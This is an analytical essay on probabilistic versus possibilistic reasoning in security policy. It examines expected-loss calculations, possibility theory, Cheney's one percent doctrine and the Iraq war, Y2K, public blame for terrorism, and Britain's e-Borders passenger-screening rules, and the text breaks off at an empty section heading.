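# The shift from probabilistic to possibilistic reasoning in security decisions

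## What it means to decide on probability or on possibility

Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, security scholars have argued that governments increasingly act against dangers because they can imagine them rather than because they judge them likely. They call this a shift from probabilistic to possibilistic reasoning. Most of the argument has concerned counter-terrorism, including the computer screening of travellers at borders and US Vice-President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine", which treated a very small chance of a nuclear-armed terrorist as a certainty. More recently, the same dispute has arisen over predictions that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, and over AI models that companies or governments withhold because they cannot rule out a danger.

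Reasoning is probabilistic when it weighs outcomes by how likely they are, so that a large enough change in likelihood changes the decision. It is possibilistic when an outcome counts because somebody can imagine it or cannot rule it out, however unlikely. Quoting a percentage does not make a decision probabilistic, because a minister who cites a 5% chance of an attack might have made the same decision at 0.05%.

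### Probability and expected loss

A probability is commonly read as either a frequency or a subjective degree of belief. A frequency comes from counting events. If 2 in every 1,000 insured houses burn each year, the insurer puts the chance of a fire at 0.2%. A subjective probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and it needs no record of past events. *Integrating Case Based And Rule Based Reasoning* (Dutta and Bonissone, 2013) describes it as a degree of gamble. Someone who gives a 5% chance to an attack on a particular station next year should be willing to bet on it at odds of about 19 to 1. The chance of an attack and the chance of no attack must still sum to 1. A forecaster who says 5% on a hundred separate occasions ought to see roughly five of the events happen, so other people can check the forecasts against what happened.

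Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $10 million. It follows that any protective measure has a break-even probability, the likelihood at which its cost equals the expected loss it prevents:

break-even probability = cost of acting ÷ size of the loss that acting would prevent

A measure that costs $2 million and would reliably stop the $10 billion loss breaks even when the chance of that loss is 1 in 5,000. If the measure would work only half the time, it breaks even at 1 in 2,500.

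Deciding on probability assumes that somebody can supply the probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can measure the odds, either from the symmetry of a die or from statistics on many similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for cases too singular to group with others. Knight wanted to explain profit, which he saw as the reward for judging what no insurer could price, but his distinction applies easily to security, where car theft is a risk and the first attack of a new kind is an uncertainty.

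Believers in subjective probability answer that a person can always put a number on a belief, even without a record of past cases. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls the view that probability suits every kind of uncertainty "probabilism" and considers a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 an important argument against it. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whether the prize is for drawing red or black. No single probability fits both choices, because preferring the known urn for red implies that the chance of red in the unknown urn is under 50%, and preferring it for black implies that it is over 50%. Probabilists say these people are making a mistake, while followers of Knight say they are responding sensibly to missing information.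 The disagreement is unresolved and carries over into arguments about security.

Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, stresses a further difficulty with assigning probabilities, which is that an analyst must first list everything that could happen, and nobody can. The usual remedy is to add a category for whatever the analyst has not thought of, but there is no way to know how much probability to give it. If the analyst gives it too little, each newly discovered scenario must take probability from those already listed, and a serious danger can end up looking negligible because the list grew. Derbyshire instead draws on the British economist G. L. S. Shackle, who graded outcomes by how surprised a person would be if they happened. Any number of rival outcomes can carry zero surprise at once, so there is no fixed total to divide among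 them.

### Three things called "possibilistic"

Possibility theory, a branch of mathematics that Lotfi Zadeh founded in 1978 and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, has the same feature. It gives each event a possibility Π between 0 and 1, where 0 means impossible and 1 means that nothing known counts against it. It also gives each event a necessity N, which measures how far the evidence forces the event to happen. In plain notation, the rules that *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) sets out include these:

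Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Suppose the police know nothing about whether there will be an attack tomorrow. Both outcomes are then fully possible, so Π(attack) = 1 and Π(no attack) = 1. By the second rule, N(attack) = 1 − Π(no attack) = 0, and N(no attack) = 0 as well. *Survey of Uncertainty Handling in Cloud Service Discovery and Composition* (2015) uses this pair, possibility 1 and necessity 0, to represent a complete lack of knowledge. If the police then learn that the group has lost its explosives and cut Π(attack) to 0.3, N(no attack) rises to 0.7, while Π(no attack) stays at 1.

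The probabilities of an attack and of no attack must add up to 1, so if the chance of an attack is 0.3, the chance of no attack is 0.7. An officer who knows nothing and has to produce probabilities might offer 0.5 and 0.5, but that is a strong claim, amounting to an attack every second day. The result also depends on how the officer lists the outcomes. If the officer splits "attack" into "attack on a train" and "attack on a plane" and gives all three outcomes equal shares, the chance of an attack rises to two in three without any new information. Under the max rule, the split makes no difference, because the possibility of one attack or the other is still 1.

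A possibility of 1 is therefore a weak statement. *Uncertainty Analysis of the Adequacy Assessment Model of a Distributed Generation System* (2012) explains a common interpretation in which necessity and possibility are the lower and upper limits on the probability. Before the news about the explosives, the probability of an attack could be anything from 0 to 1. Afterwards, it is between 0 and 0.3. Neither of the two rules includes an instruction to act.

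In October 2026 two researchers at the American Naval Postgraduate School applied this mathematics to adversaries. Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, argue that it is natural to treat "no attack" as always fully possible and to grade everything else against it. To get probabilities they divide each likelihood by the total of all of them. To get possibilities they divide by the largest. They work through a small power grid on which three kinds of blackout can happen:

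| State of the grid | Probability | Possibility | Energy not supplied (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.849 | 1 | 0 |
| Frequent, moderate blackout | 0.10 | 0.12 | 15 |
| Less frequent, large blackout | 0.05 | 0.06 | 20 |
| Rare, severe blackout | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 1,000 |

The expected loss is 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 MWh. Suppose the owner can afford to eliminate only one kind of blackout. Eliminating the moderate one reduces the expected loss to 2 MWh, and eliminating either of the others reduces it to 2.5 MWh, so a planner who minimises expected loss eliminates the moderate blackout. A planner who looks only at the worst case eliminates the severe one, because only that lowers the maximum loss, from 1,000 MWh to 20 MWh.

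The expected-loss planner would switch to the severe blackout if its probability turned out to be above 1.5 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The worst-case planner would not change the decision at any probability, unless the severe blackout were removed from the list of scenarios. Any argument with the worst-case planner is therefore about what belongs on the list. Analysts who model attackers usually give the imagined attacker a budget, such as the ability to knock out *k* components of the grid. Eisenberg and Alderson report that slight changes in *k* can lead to completely different components being identified as critical. A cutoff can also change which scenarios are considered. If both planners ignore everything graded 0.001 or lower, the severe blackout is excluded when graded by its probability of 0.001 but kept when graded by its possibility of 0.0012.

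The worst-case planner in this example uses the possibilities only to apply the cutoff, and then chooses by worst-case thinking, a decision rule that is the second thing people call possibilistic. Its strict form is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to a looser, everyday version, which he describes as imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He complains that it can support any position or its opposite. When volcanic ash from Iceland drifted over Europe that year, it could support grounding planes because they might crash, or flying them because organs might otherwise not reach transplant patients in time. Strict maximin partly escapes this objection because it compares the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of holding back, while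 the everyday version considers only one of them.

Philosophers who defend maximin tend to limit its use. Betz cites Stephen Gardiner, who would apply it only where nobody has reliable probabilities, where the people deciding care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and where the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is hard to meet in security, where a precaution may deprive somebody of liberty or life.

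In *The Politics of Possibility* (2013), the political geographer Louise Amoore uses "possibility" in another sense, to describe a way of governing in which authorities assemble possible futures from fragments of data, such as a traveller's route and method of payment, and act on them now. Her concept does not use the measures Π and N, and it can rely on ordinary statistics.

### Clarke's defence and Furedi's attack

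The first debate over the shift was about worst-case thinking, which the American sociologist Lee Clarke wanted more of. In *Worst Cases* (2005), Clarke says that it emphasises consequences over probabilities, and complains that modern people equate probability with reason itself. In an interview with his publisher, he speaks of balancing the two kinds of thinking. Airline passengers board because they know that a crash is extremely unlikely, but they also know that a serious failure at cruising height would probably kill everyone on board, and Clarke thinks it reasonable to worry about both. His later article, *Possibilistic thinking* (2008), gives the more technical reason that large disasters are too rare to yield a meaningful distribution of past events, so analysts lack the frequencies they would like to use. Clarke adds that possibilistic thinking does not ignore likelihood, and he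 proposes tools to discipline such thinking.

One of Clarke's tools is the counterfactual. At Tenerife in 1977, two Boeing 747s collided and 583 people died. By Clarke's count, perhaps a dozen things had to go wrong, and there would have been no disaster if any one of them had gone right. Tracing a worst case step by step like this is a real improvement on a bare "what if", because it gives critics a dozen specific points to dispute.

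Some of Clarke's other examples are weaker. He says that a person with life insurance is in effect betting on dying today, and that nobody thinks this irrational. But insurers price the policy from death rates, and many buyers would not take it if the premium were ten times higher. That is ordinary expected-loss reasoning, with some allowance for how badly a family would cope. The example shows that unlikely events deserve attention, which people who weigh losses by their probability had not denied. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* column, discussing his book, asked how many other priorities we should shelve in order to get ready. Clarke had suggested thinking of nursing homes as excellent terrorist targets, and by that standard it is hard to say what would not be a target.

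Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, argues in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009) that people who keep asking what could possibly go wrong come to treat the answer as what is likely to happen. He traces this habit to pessimism about knowledge. On this view, if the gravest dangers are unknowable as well as unknown, a lack of evidence is no reason to hold back, and may even seem to show how well hidden the danger is. Furedi grants that officials still appeal to risk assessment, but claims that possibilistic thinking tends to prevail where the two coexist. He thinks this helps terrorists, because they need to do little once a society expects the worst.

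Furedi offers little evidence for "tends to win". He quotes speeches, official reports and campaign literature, which show how people justify decisions, but he does not examine a set of decisions to see which ones a lower estimate of probability would have stopped. Some of his material counts against the claim. He opens with an expert panel that told the American Congress in 2008 that a biological attack on the country was likely by 2013. This was a claim about probability. The estimate may have been poor, but anyone could check it in 2013, which is not possible when an official merely declines to rule out a danger.

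The two men are closer on the principle than they sound, since Clarke also thinks likelihood should count. The main question is whether an institution under pressure can consider both a vivid disaster and its low probability. Neither of them can settle that by arguing about rationality, because it is a question about how institutions behave.

### The millennium bug

Furedi's longest example is the millennium bug. In the late 1990s experts warned that many computer programs would treat 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900 because they stored years as two digits. Furedi cites the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni, who said the bug could cause a famine in the United States, and the consultancy Gartner, which expected 30% of companies worldwide to suffer a critical software failure. Lloyd's of London announced that it would not insure a ship without a certificate that its systems were ready. Governments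 and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Very little went wrong, and Furedi concludes that the main effect of the precautions was to turn technical problems into apocalyptic threats.

The engineers reply that little went wrong because they fixed the problem. Martyn Thomas, a British professor of computing, wrote in the Gulf Times that the work prevented tens of thousands of failures, and described one that it missed. A medical screening system that had worked perfectly for a decade began to miscalculate in January 2000, and women at high risk were wrongly told they needed no further tests. Thomas is defending his own work, since an oral history from Columbia Engineering lists him as the leader of Deloitte Consulting's international teams on the problem. He concedes that some suppliers sold unnecessary upgrades.

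The closest thing to a test of the Y2K precautions is what happened in places that did little. The Australian economist John Quiggin, a sceptic, recalls in *Y2K* that the dominant view expected dire results outside the English-speaking world. Governments advised travellers to avoid countries like Italy and Russia and withdrew non-essential embassy staff, but the day passed without incident. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that those who had not prepared benefited from others' efforts, because suppliers rolled out corrected software worldwide. Newsday adds that many other countries relied less on computers than the United States did. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Robert Bennett, chairman of the Senate's Y2K committee, as saying that there had been more trouble overseas than the press reported, because people were embarrassed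 to talk about it.

These replies make the comparison between countries much less damning. They don't show that the whole sum was well spent, and it probably wasn't, but they do show that the repairs, at least, are a poor example of possibilistic thinking. An engineer could set the clock on a test machine forward to 2000 and watch whether the payroll program failed. A failure was evidence of a fault, and a clean run was a reason to leave the program alone. No comparable evidence supported the prediction of famine or, as far as one can tell from what happened, the advice to stay out of Italy. Furedi's complaint fits those two cases, but he applies it to the repairs as well.

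### Three questions to put to a decision

It therefore makes more sense to examine particular decisions than the mood of a period. Three questions are useful for this:

1. Where did the number come from? It might be a count of past events, the output of a model, or one person's judgement. Often there is no number.
2. Could anything have corrected it, such as a test, a later event or a rival estimate that somebody had to answer?
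3. Would a different number have changed the decision?

Asking whether a different probability would change the decision can mislead badly when the stakes are huge and action is cheap, even though the test seems to follow from the definition of probabilistic reasoning. In the earlier example, a measure costs $2 million and would stop a $10 billion loss. One adviser puts the chance of the loss at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but both are well above the break-even probability of 1 in 5,000, so both advisers would pay for the measure. An outsider who saw the government do the same thing on either estimate might conclude that it was ignoring likelihood, even though each adviser had weighed the cost against the expected loss.

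The difference between the two kinds of reasoning becomes clearer when the measure costs more. If the price rises to $500 million, the break-even probability becomes 1 in 20, and the advisers' estimates lead to different decisions. A government that weighs likelihood then has to find out which estimate is closer to the truth. If it goes ahead without caring, it is reasoning possibilistically, whatever figures appear in its documents. It also matters who bears the burden, because a measure that costs the ministry little can seriously harm a traveller whom it wrongly stops.

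The estimated size of the loss needs scrutiny for the same reason. If an analyst treats a harm as infinitely bad, the break-even probability is zero for any finite cost, so multiplying probability by loss leads to the same decision as arguing that "we cannot rule it out". A very large finite loss has nearly the same effect if it puts the break-even probability below every estimate that anyone would defend. The calculation still includes the likelihood, but the assumed size of the loss determines the result.

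## The one percent doctrine and the case for war in Iraq

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Dick Cheney at the White House about a campfire meeting in Afghanistan. That August, Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had discussed with Pakistani nuclear scientists how al-Qaeda might build a bomb. The journalist Ron Suskind reported Cheney's reply in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read it aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same name. If there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that the issue was not analysis or a preponderance of evidence. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind says the rule separates analysis from action and makes mere suspicion enough to act on.

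### Two accounts of one remark

Suskind reconstructed the scene from other people's memories, and Columbia Journalism Review complained about the "corny recreated conversation" in an excerpt from the book. But Tenet, who was there, confirms the gist in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007). In his account, Cheney asks whether al-Qaeda has a nuclear weapon. A CIA analyst answers that it probably does not, but that he cannot assure Cheney of this. Cheney then says that if there is a 1% chance, "you have to pursue it as if it were true".

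Tenet is not an ideal witness either. He first questioned a report that he had called the evidence on Iraq's weapons a "slam dunk", then admitted in 2005 that he had said it. A year later, according to Columbia Journalism Review, Suskind reported that Tenet did not remember saying it. Tenet also wrote his memoir after Suskind had made Cheney's remark famous. It seems safe to conclude that Cheney named 1% and urged people to act as if the danger were real, but his exact words are uncertain.

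The wording matters because the 1% applies to something different in each version. In Suskind's book it is the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, and in Tenet's memoir it is the chance that al-Qaeda already had a bomb. In Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind makes it the chance that somebody had given terrorists weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological or chemical). After the campfire meeting, the chance of some kind of help was surely far above 1%. Possession was much less likely because it required nuclear material, which one of the scientists had told bin Laden was the hardest part. "Pursue" is also milder than "response", since an intelligence agency can pursue a lead by asking questions, while a response might be a war.

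The United States' next steps fit the milder reading. President Bush sent Tenet to Pakistan the following day. President Musharraf objected that these were men hiding in caves, but he agreed to a tougher investigation. With American help, his officials gave the scientists polygraph tests and obtained confessions, including a rough bomb design that one of them had drawn for al-Qaeda. Anyone weighing expected loss would have done the same, because the investigation took few resources and produced evidence that could have raised or lowered the estimate.

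### What the rule does to a number

Suppose an attack would cost 100,000 units and preventing it for certain would cost 5,000. The break-even probability is 5,000 ÷ 100,000, or 5%. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the expected loss is 1,000, so an official who weighs expected loss waits. An official who follows Cheney's rule, as Suskind reports it, treats the attack as certain and acts because 5,000 is less than 100,000. If prevention costs only 500, the break-even probability falls to 0.5% and both officials act.

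The disagreement between them is therefore about expensive measures against unlikely attacks. It can be put as the most that each official would pay to prevent the attack:

| Chance of the attack | Limit under expected loss | Limit under the one percent doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 100,000 |

When a threat has a 1% chance of being real, the doctrine allows a hundred times as much spending as a calculation of expected loss does. Evidence that raised the chance from 1% to 50%, or lowered it again, would make no difference to an official who follows the doctrine. Only evidence that took it below 1% would matter, and hardly anyone can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance of something that has never happened. No analyst had supplied the 1% figure, which Cheney seems to have picked as a round number for "small".

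No government could apply the rule to everything, because a hundred dangers, each with a 1% chance, would require a hundred full responses. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) notes that the Bush administration plainly did not treat every such threat as certain. Tenet says Cheney never meant it to do so, or meant officials to ignore contrary evidence. But Tenet then defends a position at least as strong as the one he says people misread. He writes that "conventional risk assessments no longer applied" to weapons of mass destruction in terrorist hands, and that the government had to rule out any possibility of the terrorists succeeding.

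### From al-Qaeda's bomb to Iraq's weapons

In September 2002 the administration published a National Security Strategy that promised action against emerging threats "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) read this as applying the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental policy, to war. In its basic form, the principle holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. The strategy spoke of acting "preemptively", but lawyers traditionally reserve that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack. War against a danger that is not imminent is preventive war, which has far less support in international law.

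The strategy also claimed that a greater threat means a greater risk of inaction. This is consistent with expected-loss reasoning, since a larger potential loss lowers the break-even probability. The administration went beyond that reasoning when it shifted the burden of proof to Iraq. In the 1990s the United States and the UN Security Council had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons before taking further measures. By December 2002 the White House press secretary was saying that the burden lay with Saddam Hussein, and Secretary of State Colin Powell based his February 2003 speech to the Security Council on the same idea.

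A burden like that is very hard to meet. Stern and Wiener observe that if Iraq had disclosed some weapons, it would have been suspected of having more, and if it had denied having any, critics would have accused it of stonewalling. When inspectors returned in 2002 and found none, American intelligence agencies were unpersuaded. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, later said that the Bush administration had taken "unaccounted for" to mean "existing".

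Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld offered a general argument for discounting missing evidence. In a February 2002 briefing quoted by Furedi, he said he was always interested in reports that something had not happened, because there are "unknown unknowns", things we don't know we don't know. The distinction between known and unknown unknowns is sound, and it resembles the problem of listing every outcome before assigning probabilities. But it does little to support the case against Iraq, because whether Iraq had weapons was a known unknown that inspectors could investigate.

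When a search finds nothing, that is evidence that there is nothing to find, and a better search gives stronger evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding them if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the official's estimate should fall from 50% to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1), or about 29%. If the inspectors had only a 10% chance of success, it should fall to about 47%. Officials could reasonably have argued that the inspections were poor, but not that a clean inspection was no evidence at all.

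In public, the administration claimed to know that Iraq was a threat while also arguing that it need not wait for proof. Bush said that America faced "clear evidence of peril" and could not wait for a smoking gun that might be a mushroom cloud. Cheney said he believed that Saddam Hussein had reconstituted nuclear weapons. Tenet recalled in an interview on Michigan Public (2007) that the intelligence agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme but did not expect it to have a nuclear weapon until 2007 or 2009.

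An attack could have been unlikely even if Iraq probably had weapons. Iraq would also have had to use them against the West or pass them to terrorists, and the attack would have had to succeed. With invented figures of 90% for possession, 5% for passing them to terrorists and 20% for a successful attack, the chance of an attack succeeding by that route is 0.9%. The argument before the war was mostly about possession, although the later steps could change the estimate far more.

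### What the inquiries found

The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that the country had essentially destroyed its stocks soon after the 1991 Gulf War, and had closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996. Inquiries on both sides of the Atlantic then asked how governments had got it so wrong. Stern and Wiener collect their findings:

- The Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the key judgments in the October 2002 intelligence estimate were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. The agencies had not properly explained their uncertainty to policymakers, and their instructions to the people gathering intelligence assumed that the weapons existed.
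- In Britain, Lord Butler's committee found that the government's September 2002 dossier had dropped caveats and made thin intelligence look "fuller and firmer". The claim that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes referred to battlefield weapons, but that qualification disappeared during editing.
- A commission appointed by Bush called the agencies "dead wrong", and described the president's daily briefings as more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate itself.

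The commission's *WMD Report* recommended that policymakers press analysts to explain how much they do not know. Powell's speech shows why this was needed. According to Prados in *The CURVEBALL Affair*, a key part of his case on biological weapons relied on a single informant whose credibility others had already seriously doubted.

These findings complicate the claim that the United States went to war because of a 1% rule. If officials believed that the weapons almost certainly existed, they were acting on a high probability estimate that was badly wrong. A government willing to defend a war on a 1% chance would also have had no need to remove caveats from a dossier. Someone evidently thought that the public and legislators would want the danger to be likely before they supported a war.

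Supporters of the Iraq war used the possibilistic argument before the invasion to excuse the lack of proof, and afterwards to excuse the mistake about Iraq's weapons. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, defended the war in a speech at Sedgefield in March 2004. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Tony Blair on Terrorism and 'International Community'* (2004) describes the speech as partly an attempt to justify Britain's role in the war. Blair argued that opponents had neglected the balance of risk. He accepted that they might be right about Iraq's weapons, but thought the consequences would have been far worse if they were wrong. On this argument, finding no weapons does not count against the decision to invade.

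### Whether a war can be a precaution

The political theorist Runciman (2004) argues in *The Precautionary Principle* that Blair's argument fails because the principle can justify opposite courses of action. Schneier finds the same fault in worst-case thinking. Runciman credits the point to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had argued in lectures at Cambridge that the principle contradicts itself because people can invoke it to demand more caution or less. Blair used it both ways when he said, in a speech about taking precautions against disaster, that it was no time to err on the side of caution.

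Cheney's rule has the same defect. There was surely at least a 1% chance that invading Iraq would scatter dangerous materials or help al-Qaeda recruit. Runciman notes that the British government had been warned that invading would probably increase the threat to British targets, at least in the short term. An official who treats every 1% chance as a certainty must therefore conclude both that the invasion is necessary and that it will backfire. The rule gives an answer only if someone first chooses which dangers it covers.

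Runciman thinks governments can still compare options without knowing the probabilities, and that there was a respectable argument of this kind for the war. Nobody knew whether al-Qaeda was more likely to get a bomb from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan, but confronting Iraq was clearly less dangerous than confronting either of the others, and confronting it early was less dangerous than waiting until it was stronger. To make that argument publicly, though, Blair would have had to show that he had also weighed the risks of the occupation, and Runciman saw too little sign of long-term planning for him to do so.

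The timing is also difficult to defend. Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, recalls that the reasons given for invading in March 2003 were that troops could not fight in summer or wait in Kuwait until it was over. In retrospect, he finds these reasons absurdly trivial. Waiting would have given the inspectors more time, and the invasion could still have gone ahead later.

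Stern and Wiener are more sympathetic to acting on small chances. They calculate that a 1% annual chance of an attack killing 500,000 people means 5,000 expected deaths a year, and they would count that risk as worse than 5,000 separate deaths because people dread mass disasters more. They object that the administration considered only the benefits of acting. A proper analysis would add any incidental benefits to the reduction in the danger and compare the total with the costs and new dangers the action creates. It would also count false positives, such as a needless war, which become more common as governments try harder to avoid being surprised.

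Such an analysis was possible before the invasion. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2002 that the war would cost between about $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade, excluding casualties. The White House appeared to expect less than $100 billion, but direct spending alone had passed $150 billion by mid-2005. The economists Davis and colleagues compared the war with continued containment and favoured war, partly because they expected Saddam Hussein's government to go on killing Iraqis at its past rate. Stern and Wiener do not rule out that a small chance of weapons could have justified an invasion if the predicted costs were low, but they doubt that anyone in government did the calculation carefully. They propose that a White House office review security measures the way it already reviews environmental rules.

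### The case for acting on one percent

The doctrine's defenders are right that intelligence can underestimate a threat. Stern and Wiener cite the political scientist Peter Feaver, who lists eleven cases between 1949 and 2003, from the Soviet Union to Libya, in which a weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than the intelligence community had thought. Al-Qaeda was also hard to assess. Mowatt-Larssen (2006), who led the CIA's work on such weapons after the September 2001 attacks, said that the large amount of information obtained in Afghanistan had changed the American view of al-Qaeda's nuclear programme. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* prefers cost-benefit analysis to precaution, but concedes that such analysis relies on estimates of likelihood that are often unavailable.

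Poor intelligence can justify raising an estimate. In the earlier example, prevention costs 5,000 and breaks even at 5%. Suppose analysts put the chance of attack at 1%, but there is an even chance that they have missed something and the true figure is 10%. The probability to use is then the average, 5.5%, which makes prevention worthwhile. This gives Cheney much of what he wanted without treating a 1% chance as a certainty. Poor intelligence can also justify lowering an estimate, because agencies can report weapons programmes that do not exist, as happened in Iraq.

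The other part of the defence is that nobody can undo a nuclear explosion. In The Christian Science Monitor's *One man's quest to keep nukes away from Al Qaeda*, Mowatt-Larssen says that partial success is good enough for most things but that nuclear terrorism requires a 100% success rate. That is a good reason to spend heavily and early. He proposed securing nuclear material, which terrorists cannot do without, and having intelligence services cooperate against the black market. These measures would reduce the danger wherever the bomb came from, and they could be scaled back if the estimate proved wrong. But the deaths caused by an invasion are also irreversible, so irreversibility supports what Tenet did in Pakistan much better than the war in Iraq.

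### Probability neglect and the fear of blame

Officials may also act on remote dangers because they fear being blamed if they don't. At Sedgefield, Blair asked his audience to imagine ignoring a warning that turned out to be correct, and added, "how forgiving will people be?" Sunstein's work suggests that they would not be very forgiving. When an outcome frightens people, they tend to react to how bad it is and pay little attention to how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. He argues that governments then follow public fear and move money from ordinary dangers, such as traffic, to terrorism.

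In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) tested whether people neglect likelihood when they blame a government or set its budget. They first asked 60 undergraduates how the Department of Homeland Security should choose which attacks to prevent. Of these, 55% said it should balance likelihood against consequences, and only 1% said it should prevent the attacks for which the public would blame it most.

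Likelihood had little bearing on how much people blamed the government for failing to stop particular attacks. In the first main study, 111 Princeton undergraduates rated how much they would blame the government for failing to stop attacks on landmarks such as the Empire State Building and the Golden Gate Bridge. About an hour later, they rated how likely the attacks were. They thought truck bombs were more likely than hijacked planes (4.70 versus 3.69 on a scale up to 10) but assigned more blame for the planes (3.50 versus 2.90 on a scale up to 6). The stated death toll was the same for both methods, so severity cannot explain the difference. The correlation between a person's ratings of blame and likelihood was below 0.1 for every method of attack.

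For a harder test, the researchers recruited members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession is weighing outcomes by probability. Of 323 volunteers, 293 finished the survey. Half rated the likelihood of 14 attacks, and half rated how much they would blame the government for each. All of them then said what budget priority each attack should have. On average, priorities correlated with blame at 0.63 and with likelihood at only 0.23. The gap was wider among analysts with doctorates and at least ten years' experience, at 0.73 against 0.20.

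In the third study, 115 adults from an online panel considered 12 attacks ranging from a cyber attack to a nuclear detonation. Average budget priorities had a correlation of 0.94 with judged severity and no significant relation to likelihood. But even a planner who multiplied likelihood by loss might well rank the attacks mainly by severity, because a nuclear explosion could be thousands of times worse than a cyber attack. McGraw and colleagues found no sign that severity and likelihood combined in this way, but their check was weak because it relied on 12 attacks rated on seven-point scales.

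The fourth study tested whether telling people the likelihoods would help. Half of 180 adults saw a ranking of the same 12 attacks from most to least likely, which the researchers attributed to terrorism experts but had compiled from ordinary respondents. People who saw the ranking gave more likely attacks higher budget priority (a correlation of 0.67), while the priorities of those who didn't see it were unrelated to likelihood (0.03). Blame was unrelated to likelihood in both cases. There were only about 18 people in each group, and when the researchers analysed individuals instead of averages, the difference between budgets and blame fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

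None of the participants was an official with a real budget, so the experiments cannot show that fear of blame drove Cheney or Blair. They do show that an official has reason to expect public opinion to change after an attack. Even people who could accept beforehand that a remote danger deserves less money will probably not accept that the danger was remote.

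## Britain's e-Borders programme and Amoore's politics of possibility

Border officials make security decisions every day when they choose whom to stop. About 118 million people entered the United Kingdom in 2014-15, according to *E-borders and successor programmes* (2015), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. Almost all were harmless. From 2003, the Home Office analysed passenger data in a programme called e-Borders to try to identify the others before they arrived.

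Louise Amoore interviewed officials and software designers who worked on the e-Borders programme. In *Data derivatives*, Amoore (2011) argues that their software acts on what a traveller might do, and that it works differently from the statistics an insurer relies on. A version of that article became a chapter of her 2013 book, *The Politics of Possibility*. Inspectors and auditors later published figures on what the system did at airports, so readers can compare her account with the results.

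### Passenger data and Project Semaphore

In 2003 British officials knew almost nothing about most travellers until they reached the passport desk. An officer there had a landing card, the traveller's answers to any questions, and the Warnings Index, a database of people of interest to the authorities. The government wanted to check people before they set off, which it called "exporting the border". Airlines, ferry companies and train operators would send passenger details in advance, and officials would analyse them to keep the most dangerous people from boarding.

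Carriers hold two kinds of data. Passport data consist of a name, date of birth, nationality and document number. Booking data, which the industry calls passenger name records, can include the route, seat, baggage, travel agent and method of payment. Vine led an inspection in 2012 and 2013 as Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. In his report, *‘Exporting the border’?*, he explains that officials compared passport data with watch lists to find people they already knew about. They used booking data to find strangers whose travel fitted a suspicious pattern, a method they called Rules Based Targeting. Amoore's argument is mainly about the booking data.

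The Home Office began testing the idea with IBM in late 2004, in a pilot called Project Semaphore. In 2007 it hired a consortium led by Raytheon, an American defence company, to replace both Semaphore and the Warnings Index by April 2011. It ended the contract in July 2010, complaining that Raytheon had missed its milestones, and kept the pilot as the working system. In 2020 the National Audit Office was still reporting on attempts to replace Semaphore.

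### How the offline team wrote the rules

A designer of border software told Amoore in 2009 that an "offline team" worked out the best set of rules, which other people then used in real time. The team's mathematicians and programmers asked immigration, customs, police and counter-terrorism officers quick questions, such as what age range to set for a route that drug mules use, whether a seating pattern should count together with a one-way ticket, and whether a risk score above 50% was a useful sign at a particular time of day.

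The answers became association rules, instructions to raise a flag when certain items of data occur together. Amoore gives three examples of how one might read:

- If the passenger has previously travelled to Pakistan and stayed for over three months, and a third party paid for the flight, raise a risk flag and detain.
- If the passenger paid cash and chose a particular meal on a particular route, carry out a secondary search.
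- If one credit card paid for two tickets and the passengers are not sitting together, ask certain questions.

These examples show the form of a rule and are not evidence of what Semaphore contained. But Amoore reports one real change to the system. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair asked for Semaphore to cover flights between Pakistan and London. In her view, this added a new kind of suspect to the rules, "the British citizen of Pakistani origin".

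### From links between data to a flag

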